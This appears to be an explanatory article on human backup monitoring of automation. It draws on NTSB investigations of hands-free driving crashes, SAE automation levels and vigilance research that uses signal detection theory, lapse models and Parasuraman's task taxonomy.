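# How well people monitor automation and take over when it fails

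## What a backup monitor is asked to do

In human monitoring of automation, a machine does most of a job while a person watches it, ready to step in when it fails or meets a situation it cannot handle. Airline pilots do this with autopilots, control-room staff with power stations and chemical plants, and a growing number of drivers with cars that steer and brake by themselves. The person whose job is to intervene is a backup operator. Many backup operators spend most of their working time as passive monitors, who watch a process without controlling it and act only when something goes wrong. Psychologists have studied this kind of watching in laboratories since the 1940s. Most research on how drivers take back control from automated cars dates from the last fifteen years.

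A crash in San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February 2024 illustrates the job. At 9:48 p.m., a man was travelling east on Interstate 10 in a Ford Mustang Mach-E, using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free highway driving system. A Honda CR-V was stopped in his lane. The road was straight and well lit, traffic was sparse, and he had a clear view of the Honda for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at his speed of 74.7 mph. Neither he nor the car braked or steered, and the Honda's driver died. These details come from *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on this crash and a similar one in Philadelphia.

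Ford could have predicted the car's error, because it had designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car is traveling above 65 mph. At long range, the sensors are prone to mistake a sign or a bridge abutment for a stopped car, and braking hard for a sign endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual contains an instruction to keep eyes on the road at all times, but nothing specific about this limit. The separate automatic emergency braking system did not engage either.

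That left the driver to avoid the Honda. A camera on the steering column tracked his gaze, and the system sounded alerts 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact because he had looked away from the road for at least five seconds each time. Neither alert was about the Honda. In the final five seconds he looked mostly at the navigation display, following directions to a charging station. NTSB puts his total forward gaze in those seconds at no more than 0.4 seconds in one passage and at about one second in another. His last look at the road lasted 0.2 seconds, too short for him to recognise the hazard and begin to avoid it, but long enough to reset the timer behind the alerts. Another driver, some seconds ahead of him, had changed lanes in time to avoid the same Honda.

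### Three links

To prevent the crash, the Ford's driver had to notice that the car was not going to stop, resume control while there was still room, and then brake or steer in a way that avoided the Honda without causing a different collision. If any one of these links breaks, the backup fails. In terms of probability:

P(crash averted) = P(notices) × P(resumes control in time, having noticed) × P(does the right thing, having resumed control in time)

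If each of the three terms were 90%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the person would avert about 73% of the crashes. The second and third terms are conditional because the steps affect one another. A person who notices late, for example, has less time for everything else. NTSB cites a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens in which a hazard appeared just as drivers looked back up from a display inside the car. Drivers took an average of 2 seconds to respond after glances longer than 1.6 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds after glances shorter than 1.1 seconds. They crashed more often after the longer glances and never crashed after the shorter ones.

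In San Antonio the failure was in noticing the hazard. The Philadelphia crash, eight days later, shows how the time to resume control can shrink. Another Mach-E in BlueCruise mode hit two stopped cars at 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit, and two people died. The sight line to the stopped cars was at least 524 feet, which gives about 5 seconds at the Ford's speed and 7.9 seconds at the limit. Traffic ahead may have left even less time. Moments earlier, a woman driving a Hyundai had swerved around the same stopped cars, then lost control and struck the barriers on both sides of the road. Nothing in the investigation suggests that she was backing up an automated system, but a backup operator who noticed in time could also swerve and lose control.

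Intervening can also cause harm when the automation has not failed. In June 2026, a Tesla ran into a house in Katy, Texas, at highway speed and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. Federal investigators concluded that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026).

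Researchers mostly measure the links separately. Vigilance research, which began with Norman Mackworth's wartime work on radar operators, studies noticing. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews its first 75 years. In a typical experiment, a person watches a dull display for half an hour or more and reports rare signals, but doesn't have to regain control of a system. The experimenter counts how many signals the person catches.

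Takeover research is about how people resume control. Its main measure is takeover time, the time from an alert or a critical event to the person's first deliberate control input. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies of takeover time, nearly all of them simulator experiments. It divides the process into stages: the driver perceives the alert or event, works out what it means, chooses a response, moves hands and feet back to the controls, and acts. The driver has to do all of this within the time budget, the time available before the car reaches the limit of what it can handle. A loud alert removes most of the need for drivers to notice the problem themselves, so a short average takeover time from a study that uses one is poor evidence about a driver who gets no alert.

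For the last step, some of the same simulator studies record takeover quality, or how safely and smoothly people drive once they have control again. Older research on pilots and plant operators examines what happens to the skills themselves. Crash investigations and the records of backup operators in service cover every step, but they rarely include recordings good enough to show which one failed.

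### Finding a failure and answering a request

Whether a person notices a failure depends heavily on whether anything prompts them to look. In one version of the backup job, the person has to find the failure unaided. In the other, the machine detects that it is reaching its limits and issues a takeover request, an alert that the person must resume control. The two jobs look alike from outside the car, and people often cite evidence about one in arguments about the other.

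The usual terms for driving automation in cars come from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), an engineering standard that defines levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, while the driver must watch the road at all times and spot both hazards and failures of the automation. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, summarizes the driver's role as "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". BlueCruise is a Level 2 system. United Nations rules on such systems, which EUR-Lex publishes for the European Union, state that the systems assist but never replace the driver, who always remains responsible for control.

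At Level 3, conditional automation, the car both drives and watches the road. The person may do something else but must stay available to resume driving on request, as the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an American industry group, explains. The standard's term for this person is "fallback-ready user". FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a European glossary that follows the SAE definition, includes a duty that short descriptions of Level 3 tend to omit. The user must also respond to evident failures in the vehicle itself, presumably including a burst tyre, even if the car makes no request. At Level 4, the standard no longer assumes there is such a person.

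Test cars do not fit neatly into this scheme. Even when a company is developing a Level 4 car, somebody has to sit in the prototype and watch it until the company knows how often it fails and whether it can detect its own failures. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020) covers the training of these "in-vehicle fallback test drivers" for prototypes of Levels 3 to 5. The Uber prototype that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had one on board. A test driver's task is in practice much closer to a Level 2 driver's than to a Level 3 user's, whatever level the finished car will have. An assessor should therefore classify the role by what the person has to detect without help, and treat the car's advertised level only as a hint.

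Drivers also confuse the two jobs, and equipment can encourage this. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) requires eyes on the road at all times, so monitoring it is an unaided job. Yet the US road safety regulator is investigating crashes in which the system failed to alert drivers to take control in fog and other poor visibility. Condon notes that the inquiry could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars. If a system usually gives warnings, a driver can easily start waiting for them. Telling people about the system's limits may not be enough. In San Antonio, the NTSB found evidence that the driver understood what BlueCruise could and could not do, but it still attributed his inattention to overreliance on the system.

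Carmakers are also now choosing to sell systems that give drivers the unaided job. BMW's Level 3 system lets drivers in Germany read or watch a film in slow motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h, and Mercedes' does so at up to 95 km/h, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*. In February, electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reported that both companies were dropping the feature because it was too expensive for the few situations in which it worked, and were turning to what they call Level 2+. One of the people behind the SAE standard had already told Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) that no such level exists, because a person is either driving or not. Mercedes plans to bring a supervised system for hands-free highway driving at up to 85 mph to the United States in spring 2027, according to DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free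 Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*.

### Vigilance and the states people confuse with it

"Inattention", the common explanation when a monitor misses something in plain view, covers several different conditions. Vigilance is the ability to stay watchful for infrequent, unpredictable signals over a long period. In *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) give the example of driving on a long, straight highway with little traffic, where the driver seldom has to respond to anything. They contrast this with driving in the city at rush hour, which requires constantly processing many things at once, and use the term "sustained attention" for that. They also think researchers use the term "vigilance" inconsistently. Klein and Feltmate disagree and accept the dictionary's "alertly watchful". A rested, sober driver with eyes on the road and nothing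 else to do would show a failure of vigilance in the strict sense if, after forty quiet minutes, they did not register that the car ahead had stopped.

Arousal is the body's general readiness to react, and it is not directed at anything in particular. Too little or too much arousal harms monitoring. For example, a driver still shaken by a near miss may watch the road less well because they are highly aroused. Fatigue builds up over long work. A courier nine hours into a shift may check the mirrors less often without being close to falling asleep. Sleepiness is the pressure to fall asleep, which a person can feel without having worked, for instance when driving home from a party at four in the morning. A distracted person is paying attention to something else, as the San Antonio driver was to the navigation display.

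A safeguard against one of these states may do nothing about another. Ford's gaze camera detects only distraction. The company has a separate feature for drowsiness, but it relies on irregularities in the driver's steering, so it is of no use while the car steers itself. The states are also hard to tell apart after the fact. Klein and Feltmate point out that whether a person falls asleep, looks away or daydreams, an experiment's data show the same stretch with no responses.

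San Antonio is a case of distraction and is weak evidence about long watches, because the trip had lasted only about half an hour and investigators found no sign of fatigue. The NTSB blamed the navigation display together with complacency, which in this field means checking an automated system less when it has usually worked. The Philadelphia driver had probably been using a phone, but also had an estimated blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, around twice the legal threshold.

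### Bainbridge's irony

A monitor who is alert and looking in the right place may still be badly prepared to act. Bainbridge (1983) explained why in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about process plants and flight decks. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which tends to be the rare and difficult interventions. Automation also takes away the daily practice that would have prepared the operator for them. An expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner at the controls, yet taking over requires more skill than usual because something is already wrong.

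Bainbridge also noted that operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over within seconds has to act on very little information. Bainbridge concluded from all this that the most successful automation, which rarely needs help, may require the greatest investment in training.

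Bainbridge's paper presents few data of its own, and some parts of its argument apply to cars better than others. Most people who use a Level 2 system still drive by hand on other roads, so their skills probably fade more slowly than a plant operator's, but the point about information applies to them fully. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that the field treats human variability as a liability, even though few of its own remedies would work without people's ability to adapt. That complaint is fair, but it is consistent with Bainbridge's argument. The ability to improvise is the main reason to keep a person in the role, and it depends on knowing the process well.

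Anyone assessing a backup role has to work through roughly these questions, in an order that lets the early answers feed the later ones:

1. Can the person tell a real failure from ordinary events, and will they report it?
2. How fast does their detection decline during a watch, and what causes the decline?
3. How much worse does detection become when the automation almost never fails?
4. How long does the person need to resume control?
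5. How much warning should the system give, and how well do people use it?
6. Are some people reliably better at monitoring than others?
7. Which watch lengths, alerts and side tasks keep a monitor attentive?
8. Do the estimates agree with the records of backup operators in service?
9. How far does the evidence carry over to people who supervise AI software agents?
10. How much risk does the backup operator actually remove?

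## Testing whether a monitor still detects signals

An engineer sits in a prototype car and watches how its software handles slower traffic ahead. The car usually brakes in good time. Sometimes it brakes late but adequately, and occasionally it doesn't brake at all because the test organisers have planted a failure. The engineer catches 90% of the planted failures in the first half hour and 75% an hour later.

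The engineer's hit rate could have fallen because they had become worse at recognising failures, because they recognised failures perfectly well but had begun to wait for more evidence before braking, or because they spent a sixth of the time thinking about something else. These changes call for different remedies, and the hit rate alone doesn't show which one occurred. Hemmerich and colleagues note that vigilance researchers have still relied heavily on it, and Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) criticise this reliance at greater length in *Beyond detection rate*.

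### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists began applying to human judgment in the 1950s, adds a second measure, the false alarm rate. This is the share of ordinary events that the monitor wrongly reports as signals. In the theory, every event gives the monitor some evidence that something is wrong. Ordinary events vary, and so does the monitor's impression of them. Late braking, for example, looks more alarming than early braking. Plotted over many ordinary events, the strength of the evidence forms a bell curve. Critical signals form a second bell curve, which has a higher average and usually overlaps the first. The monitor reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a cutoff, called the criterion.

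Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. To calculate it, put the peak for ordinary events at 0, the peak for signals at d′ and the cutoff at k. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(50%) = 0, z(90%) ≈ 1.28 and z(5%) ≈ −1.64. The false alarm rate F is the part of the ordinary curve beyond the cutoff, which makes z(F) = −k. The hit rate H is the part of the signal curve beyond it, which makes z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting one from the other gives

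d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The usual measure of the criterion, c, is the distance from the cutoff to the midpoint between the peaks, k − d′/2. In terms of the two rates,

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

At c = 0 the monitor favours neither answer. A positive c means they are reluctant to report a signal. Both formulas assume the curves are normal and equally wide.

If the engineer starts with 90% hits and 5% false alarms, d′ is 1.28 + 1.64 ≈ 2.93 and c is about 0.18. What the later 75% means depends on the false alarms:

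| Period and cause | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the watch | 90% | 5% | 2.93 | 0.18 |
| Later, with a stricter criterion | 75% | 1.2% | 2.93 | 0.79 |
| Later, with poorer discrimination | 75% | 5% | 2.32 | 0.49 |
| Later, with no response to one event in six | 75% | 4.2% | 2.41 | 0.53 |

If false alarms have fallen to about 1.2%, the engineer discriminates as well as before and only the criterion has moved. If they are still 5%, d′ has dropped to 2.32. In that case c also rises, even though the cutoff is still 1.64 standard deviations above the ordinary peak, because c is measured from the midpoint between the two peaks, which is now closer to the ordinary peak.

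In the last row, an engineer who lapses for a sixth of the events, and is unchanged the rest of the time, loses a sixth of both hits and false alarms. The formulas then show lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion, although neither has changed. More data would be of limited help in telling lapses from poorer discrimination. In 400 ordinary events, the tester would expect 20 false alarms from poorer discrimination and about 17 from lapses, a difference smaller than the chance variation of about four in such counts.

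### The dispute over sensitivity

The British psychologist Donald Broadbent explained signal detection theory to vigilance researchers at a 1961 symposium, according to Klein and Feltmate. One participant had found that people detected more signals and gave fewer false alarms after practice, and supposed that their criterion had become stricter. Broadbent replied that it had not, since a stricter criterion lowers both rates. When hits rise and false alarms fall, the curves for signal and noise must have moved farther apart.

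Two experimental papers in 1963 then gave opposite accounts of what happens during a watch. Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that people's criterion became stricter, although the hit rate in their study did not decline. Jane Mackworth and Taylor had people watch a steadily moving clock hand for brief pauses, and found that d′ fell. This happened even in a forced-choice version, where people had to pick out the signal from several alternatives, so reluctance to report couldn't affect the result. Two years later Broadbent and Gregory used a light that flashed every 3.5 seconds and was occasionally a little brighter. They asked for a yes or no and a confidence rating after each flash, and again found no fall in d′.

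For a while, researchers attributed the decline in detection more to a stricter criterion than to a loss of sensitivity. In 1970 Swets and Kristofferson reviewed more than ten studies that found no sensitivity loss, while the most consistent losses came from the moving-clock task. In 1977 Swets reported that the criterion almost always became stricter, and that when sensitivity (d′) fell significantly, it fell by about 20%. Opinion shifted back toward sensitivity loss after a 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues found it in many kinds of task.

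Thomson, Besner and Smilek disputed that view in 2016. They argued that in modern vigilance tasks, which are short and easy, people make so few false alarms that the false alarm rate cannot fall further. A stricter criterion then reduces only the hits, so the calculated sensitivity falls.

A simple example reproduces the artefact. A monitor with 90% hits and a true false alarm rate of 0.1% has a d′ of 4.37. If the monitor becomes stricter and d′ stays the same, hits might fall to 75% and the true false alarm rate to about 0.01%. With 200 ordinary events in each period, the tester should expect 0.2 false alarms early and 0.02 later, and will most likely count none in either. Since z(0) is minus infinity, analysts commonly add half a false alarm to the count and one to the number of events, which makes the rate 0.25% in both periods. With uncorrected hit rates, d′ then appears to fall from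 4.09 to 3.48. This correction did well in simulations with low false alarm rates, but no correction can recover a change in the false alarm rate when the count is zero in both periods.

People monitoring real systems seldom raise false alarms, because most of what they watch is plainly normal, failures are rare, and a needless intervention can be embarrassing or dangerous. The vigilance researcher Jerison remarked in the 1970s that observers were notorious for making few or no false alarms.

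To avoid this problem, Thomson and colleagues included ordinary events that people would sometimes mistake for signals. Their online volunteers watched a stream of words for about 12 minutes and responded to four-legged animals, such as "llama". For one group, a tenth of the words were lures, which named animals without four legs, such as "lobster" and "walrus". When the researchers counted all responses, both sensitivity and willingness to report seemed to decline. When they compared only the signals with the lures, willingness to report still declined, but sensitivity did not.

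Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, objected that volunteers could have done the task anywhere and with anyone, and that most vigilance tasks last at least half an hour. They also argued that adding lures to neutral words and signals produces three curves, two possible cutoffs and three possible values of d′, of which the analysis had picked one. This is a good reason not to treat the lure result as a general measure of sensitivity. Their other main argument was that one can't dismiss a sensitivity loss because of very low false alarm rates, since those rates distort estimates of the criterion as well as of sensitivity. But that distortion also prevents such data from establishing a loss.

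The same five researchers then ran the lure task in a laboratory with 130 students, who had to hand over their watches and switch off their phones. *Can Vigilance Tasks Be Administered Online?* (Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues, 2018) reports that the criterion became stricter over time, as in the original, and that sensitivity rose, whether measured by d′ or by lures alone. The researchers warn against drawing broad conclusions from the lure measure, but the rise is hard to reconcile with their earlier argument that sensitivity declines, at least for a 12-minute task.

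Some of the confusion came from the choice of formula. Many researchers had replaced d′ with A′, which they believed to need fewer assumptions:

A′ = ½ + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)]

McCarley, Yamani and Gyles found in simulations that A′ falls whenever the criterion moves away from neutral, even when true sensitivity is constant. In the engineer's example, if hits drop from 90% to 75% and false alarms from 5% to 1.2%, A′ drops from 0.960 to 0.933 although d′ doesn't change. Klein and Feltmate's own laboratory had earlier reported a significant loss of sensitivity based on a smaller drop in A′, from about 0.905 to 0.886.

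### Separating lapses

McCarley and Yamani proposed a way to estimate lapses as well. The experimenter presents signals and non-signals of many different strengths and plots how often people report each one. The result is an S-shaped psychometric curve. A stricter criterion shifts the curve sideways, and poorer discrimination makes it flatter. Lapses lower its top, because a person who isn't attending misses even the most obvious signal. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, use a model of the form

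P(report) = (1 − λ) × Φ((s − k)/σ) + λ × g

where s is the strength of the event, k the criterion, σ the noise in the person's judgment, λ the lapse rate and g the chance of reporting something anyway during a lapse. Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. Since the equation has four unknowns, a single hit rate and a single false alarm rate can't determine them.

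Gyles and colleagues had 180 people play cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds, participants saw four three-digit readings, which averaged 490 for normal network activity and 510 for an attack, and judged which was occurring. Their hit rate barely changed over 12 minutes, but their estimated lapse rate rose from 5% to 7% while their judgments became slightly more accurate. A stable hit rate can therefore hide changes that offset each other.

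When McCarley and Yamani first used psychometric curves, in 2021, they found a stricter criterion, more lapses and a loss of sensitivity. Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez then applied the method to a large existing data set in which a conventional analysis had shown a highly significant loss of sensitivity. They found evidence for lapses instead. *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again* (Inman, Sato and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result from a preregistered replication, in which the researchers fixed their analysis plan in advance.

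*Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley, Gyles and colleagues, 2026) tested for a loss of sensitivity under conditions meant to produce one. The 356 participants judged the distance between two small marks in visual noise 40 times a minute. Their criterion became stricter and their lapses increased, but the data gave decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. The paper also traces an apparent loss in an earlier study to a badly specified model.

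Several of these studies share authors and methods, so independent agreement is useful. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, used a simpler safeguard. They had people judge every image in a stream as short or long, so they could identify any missing answer as an omission. Over successive blocks of about five minutes, the criterion became stricter and d′ did not change significantly. Omissions increased, but they didn't account for the shift in criterion.

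Some studies still report losses of d′. In an 18-minute task described in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, d′ fell substantially, though less among people who received feedback. But that analysis used only hit and false alarm rates, so lapses could have produced some of the fall. Klein and Feltmate think it would be wrong to reject sensitivity losses in every situation, and the forced-choice result from 1963 supports them. An assessor can reasonably start by assuming that a monitor who misses more failures has become more reluctant to report them or has stopped attending for periods. Showing that sensitivity has fallen requires data that can rule out both explanations.

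### What the standard tests measure

An assessor may prefer an existing test to a new one. The four tests in the table are common in research. Klein and Feltmate, and Hemmerich and colleagues, describe all four.

| Test | What the person does | What it measures | Main limitation for assessing a backup operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mackworth clock test | Watches a hand jump around a dial, originally for two hours, and reports rare double jumps | Hits, misses and response times | False alarms are usually too few to separate sensitivity from criterion |
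| Psychomotor Vigilance Task (PVT) | Stops a timer as soon as it appears, usually for ten minutes or less | Response times and the share of very slow responses | Every event is an obvious signal, so there is nothing to discriminate |
| Sustained Attention to Response Task (SART) | Presses a key for every digit except one, such as 3 | Wrong presses, missed presses and response times | The person acts constantly and must occasionally hold back |
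| ANTI-Vea | Judges the direction of an arrow, uses a different key if the arrow is out of line, and sometimes stops a timer | Detection and speed of reaction, separately | The person is busy on every trial, and about a quarter of trials are displaced arrows |

The clock test most closely resembles a passive monitor's job. The PVT has a narrower use. It detects the effects of lost sleep, even in a three-minute version, so an employer could use it to check whether an operator is fit to start a shift. However, a good score doesn't show that the operator would recognise a failure. PVT researchers use "lapse" for any response slower than about half a second, which is much milder than failing to respond at all.

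People who make more errors on the SART also report more absent-minded mistakes in everyday life, and errors are more frequent after a brain injury. But Skinner and Giesbrecht point out that the test depends on the ability to stop a habitual action, whereas a backup operator has to start an unusual one. The ANTI-Vea measures detection and speed separately, which helps because someone can respond slowly yet detect signals well, or the reverse. None of the tests involves resuming control of a system.

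### A test for a particular job

For a backup role it is better to build the test from the job itself. In the engineer's case it could work as follows.

1. Plant failures of several strengths. Some should be hard to tell from late but adequate braking. Swets and Kristofferson recommended signals weak enough for d′ to lie between 1 and 2. Others should be so obvious that no attentive person could miss them.
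2. Include enough near-failures to produce false alarms. The same reviewers suggested a rate above 2%. Count false alarms to near-failures separately from those to plainly normal events, because they involve different discriminations. Asking for a judgment or a confidence rating after every event provides more information still.
3. Record response times. In an experiment by Jenkins in 1958, people detected most and made fewest false reports when they were also responding fastest to a separate light. Slower responses can reveal a decline while the hit rate is still high, but they don't identify the cause, since a stricter criterion and poorer discrimination should both slow people down.
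4. Estimate lapses from the obvious failures. If the engineer misses 5 of 30 in the later period, the estimated lapse rate is one in six. Provided the engineer does nothing during a lapse, dividing the later hit and false alarm rates by five-sixths gives the rates while attending. In the last row of the engineer's table, this turns 75% and 4.2% back into 90% and 5%.
5. Calculate d′ and c from the adjusted rates, and compare the early and late periods. With graded failures, it is better to fit the whole psychometric curve.

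The main difficulty is getting enough data. With 20 planted failures in a period, chance alone moves one person's hit rate by about 10 percentage points in either direction, which is most of the fall the tester is looking for. With 100 failures, it moves the rate by about 4 points. The tester will usually have to combine several sessions or several people. Changes in the lapse rate are also hard to estimate accurately. When Gyles and colleagues ran their model on simulated data for which the true lapse rates were known, it tended to underestimate these changes.

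A test full of failures and near-failures also doesn't much resemble the job. Jerison objected to engineering more false alarms because doing so might remove the features that make a watch hard to keep. One solution is to run two tests. The test with many failures and near-failures shows why detection declines, and a second test with as few planted failures as practical better indicates how many failures the person would catch on the job.

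If d′ has fallen, the failure has to become easier to recognise. For example, a display could show which obstacles the car has detected, or the engineer could practise on recordings of real failures and near-failures. If the lapse rate has risen, shorter watches, breaks and alerts that bring back the person's attention are more promising, because a clearer display will do little for someone who isn't looking at it. Telling people to concentrate probably won't help, as urging them to be especially attentive had no effect in Norman Mackworth's experiments.

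If the monitor's criterion has become stricter, the remedy is to change what the monitor expects and what happens after a mistake. One option is to plant failures and give feedback on them. In the 18-minute experiment, people who received feedback kept up their hit rate and became less reluctant to report than the others. An organisation that questions its drivers after every unnecessary takeover is likely to get the opposite result. However, lowering the criterion also increases false alarms. If the engineer's hit rate went back up from 75% to 90% with d′ unchanged, the false alarm rate would go back up from 1.2% to 5%. In 400 ordinary encounters with slower traffic, that means about 20 needless interventions instead of 5.

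## Estimating how fast detection will decline on a watch

The engineer who caught 90% of planted failures in the first half hour and 75% an hour later was only an illustration. Anyone planning a real watch needs to know how far and how soon detection is likely to fall. The first measurements grew out of Norman Mackworth's work for the Royal Air Force in 1943 on why radar operators missed German submarines, as Hemmerich and colleagues recount.

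### Mackworth's clock

The operators searched the Bay of Biscay from the air, watching a screen for small blips during long flights. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies Press review chapter on tank crews, reports that they missed more blips the longer they watched, even though they were well trained and had good reason to try hard.

Mackworth reproduced the task with a simple device. Military personnel sat alone facing a plain white surface, on which a 6-inch pointer moved round like a clock hand, one step every second. Occasionally it jumped two steps at once, and they had to press a key. Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, or about one movement in a hundred. Some gaps between double jumps were much longer than others.

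In the two-hour version, detection fell by about 10 percentage points after the first half hour and then declined slowly. Noyes notes in a history of human supervisory control that people also took longer to respond to the double jumps they did catch. Mackworth found the same early drop with a simulated radar screen and when people listened for tones that lasted slightly too long.

*Perception and Communication* (Broadbent, 1958) describes several changes to the routine that removed the drop in detection. When two people took alternate half hours, each returned from the rest at full efficiency. A loudspeaker message after every signal, telling the person whether they had caught or missed it, kept detection steady for the full two hours. So did the stimulant benzedrine, while dummy tablets had no effect. In another version, people waited for a telephone call that came after an hour and asked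 them to do even better. Detection returned to its starting level, then fell again within about half an hour. Shalev adds that waiting for the call made people perform worse overall.

Mackworth also tried a warning. A second display showed an aircraft approaching a danger zone, and people knew to expect more signals once it arrived, but their detection declined as usual. Mackworth's curve describes someone who is alone, gets no feedback and has nothing to interrupt them. In later work, Fraser at first failed to find the decline and suspected that his own presence in the room was the reason. A direct comparison confirmed that people detected more when he stayed.

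### The usual loss and its spread

Mackworth's figures come from a few tasks. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies in which people watched for a simple visual signal. The pooled raw results showed almost no relation between detection and time on watch. Teichner thought this was because few experimenters had properly measured how well people could detect the signals before the watch began. Instead, he grouped the results by the best score in the first half hour and fitted a curve to each group by eye. On average, detection fell by about 10 percentage points, with half of the drop within 15 minutes and nearly all of it within 35.

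Many experiments produced losses well above 10 points, and about as many produced smaller ones. The fitted curve levelled off near 70% for groups that began at 90–99% and didn't fall for those that began at 30–39%. Losses were largest in tasks that kept the eyes busy, such as following a moving pointer or checking several positions in turn. Teichner excluded the moving-clock task, in which people watch a sweeping hand for brief pauses, from the average because its losses were so large.

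Teichner's method probably exaggerates the loss somewhat. A person's best early score is partly luck, so later scores would tend to be lower even without a real decline. On the other hand, many experimenters reported detection only in blocks of 10 to 30 minutes, which hides the steepest part of the decline.

Detection can decline sooner when a task is demanding. When Jerison had people watch three displays at once, detection began to fall from the first signal, according to National Academies Press. Researchers can now produce a decline within minutes by making a task harder, but Shalev considers it an open question whether this is the same phenomenon as a decline over an hour. A 12-minute experiment therefore may not show how detection will decline over a two-hour watch.

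### Two features of the task

In 1976 Raja Parasuraman and Roy Davies presented a classification of vigilance tasks, meant to predict which ones reduce sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from ordinary events. The reduction seemed to depend on two features of the task, but not on whether people watched or listened or on how many sources they monitored.

The first is the kind of comparison. In a simultaneous task, everything the monitor needs to recognise a signal is present at once. In a successive task, the monitor has to compare each event with a standard held in memory. The second is the event rate, which counts as high if a new event arrives at least every 2.5 seconds, or 24 times a minute. A factory inspector looking for underfilled bottles could have any of four jobs:

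| | 10 bottles a minute | 40 bottles a minute |
|---|---|---|
| **Simultaneous:** a correctly filled bottle stands beside the belt | Compares each bottle with the reference, with time to spare | Makes the same comparison every 1.5 seconds |
| **Successive:** there is no reference bottle | Compares each bottle with a remembered level, with time to spare | Compares with a remembered level every 1.5 seconds; the only job in which the taxonomy predicts a loss of sensitivity |

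Parasuraman tested this in two experiments published in 1979, which Klein and Feltmate describe. In the first, people heard either 15 or 30 sounds a minute for 45 minutes. Some did a simultaneous task, listening for a tone inside a burst of noise. Others did a successive task, listening for a slightly louder tone in a series of otherwise identical ones. Signals came about once a minute at the slow rate and twice a minute at the fast rate, so they made up the same share of sounds. After every sound, people rated how confident they were that it had been a signal. Hits and false alarms both fell in all four conditions, a sign that people grew more reluctant to report signals. Sensitivity fell only in the successive task at the fast rate.

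But the two tasks differed in more than memory, since only the simultaneous one required people to pick a sound out of noise. Parasuraman's second experiment removed that difference by using pairs of flashing lights. In the first task, both lights dimmed slightly, so people had to compare them with the brightness they remembered. In the second, only one dimmed, so they could compare it with the other light. In the third, a small circle appeared inside one of the lights. Hits fell in all three tasks, but sensitivity again fell only when people had to rely on memory.

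### See's meta-analysis

In 1995 See and colleagues checked the taxonomy against 42 newer studies from 1980 to 1992, which contained 138 conditions. For each condition they took the drop in measured sensitivity between the first and last periods of the watch and divided it by a measure of how much that change varied from person to person. The average effect was 0.71, and the great majority of conditions showed a drop. They also separated sensory signals, such as a brighter light, from cognitive ones, such as a zero among blurred digits.

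| Mean effect (number of conditions) | Low event rate | High event rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous comparison, sensory signal | 0.91 (7) | 0.74 (30) |
| Simultaneous comparison, cognitive signal | 0.00 (1) | 0.47 (30) |
| Successive comparison, sensory signal | 0.38 (15) | 0.72 (45) |
| Successive comparison, cognitive signal | 0.78 (3) | 0.76 (5) |

The table covers 136 conditions from Klein and Feltmate's review. Their average effect is about 0.64 if each condition counts equally. The overall figure of 0.71 presumably comes from weighting them differently.

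Under the taxonomy, only successive tasks at high event rates should have shown a loss. But simultaneous sensory tasks at high rates showed just as large a loss, and simultaneous sensory tasks at low rates showed the largest, though that result rests on only seven conditions. In a regression, the predicted loss rose from almost nothing at the slowest event rates to about 1.0 at the fastest for successive sensory tasks, and to about 0.5 for simultaneous cognitive tasks. For simultaneous sensory and successive cognitive tasks, it fell slightly as event rate increased.

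Reviewers in the 1970s had concluded that sensitivity usually holds steady. The disagreement is probably due partly to method, because they mostly checked whether each study had found a statistically significant drop, and a small experiment can easily miss a real one. Averaging across studies can detect small drops that occur in many of them. The mix of tasks may also have contributed, because about four in five of See's conditions had high event rates.

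Averaging can't remove a bias that the experiments share, however. If people in most of them raised very few false alarms, a stricter criterion could have been mistaken for a loss of sensitivity, as Thomson and colleagues argued about modern vigilance tasks. See's average is good evidence that measured sensitivity usually falls, but it doesn't show how much of the fall is real. The recent experiments that estimated lapses separately mostly found no loss of sensitivity, even at a high event rate. Klein and Feltmate would like researchers to repeat the classification with methods that avoid such artefacts.

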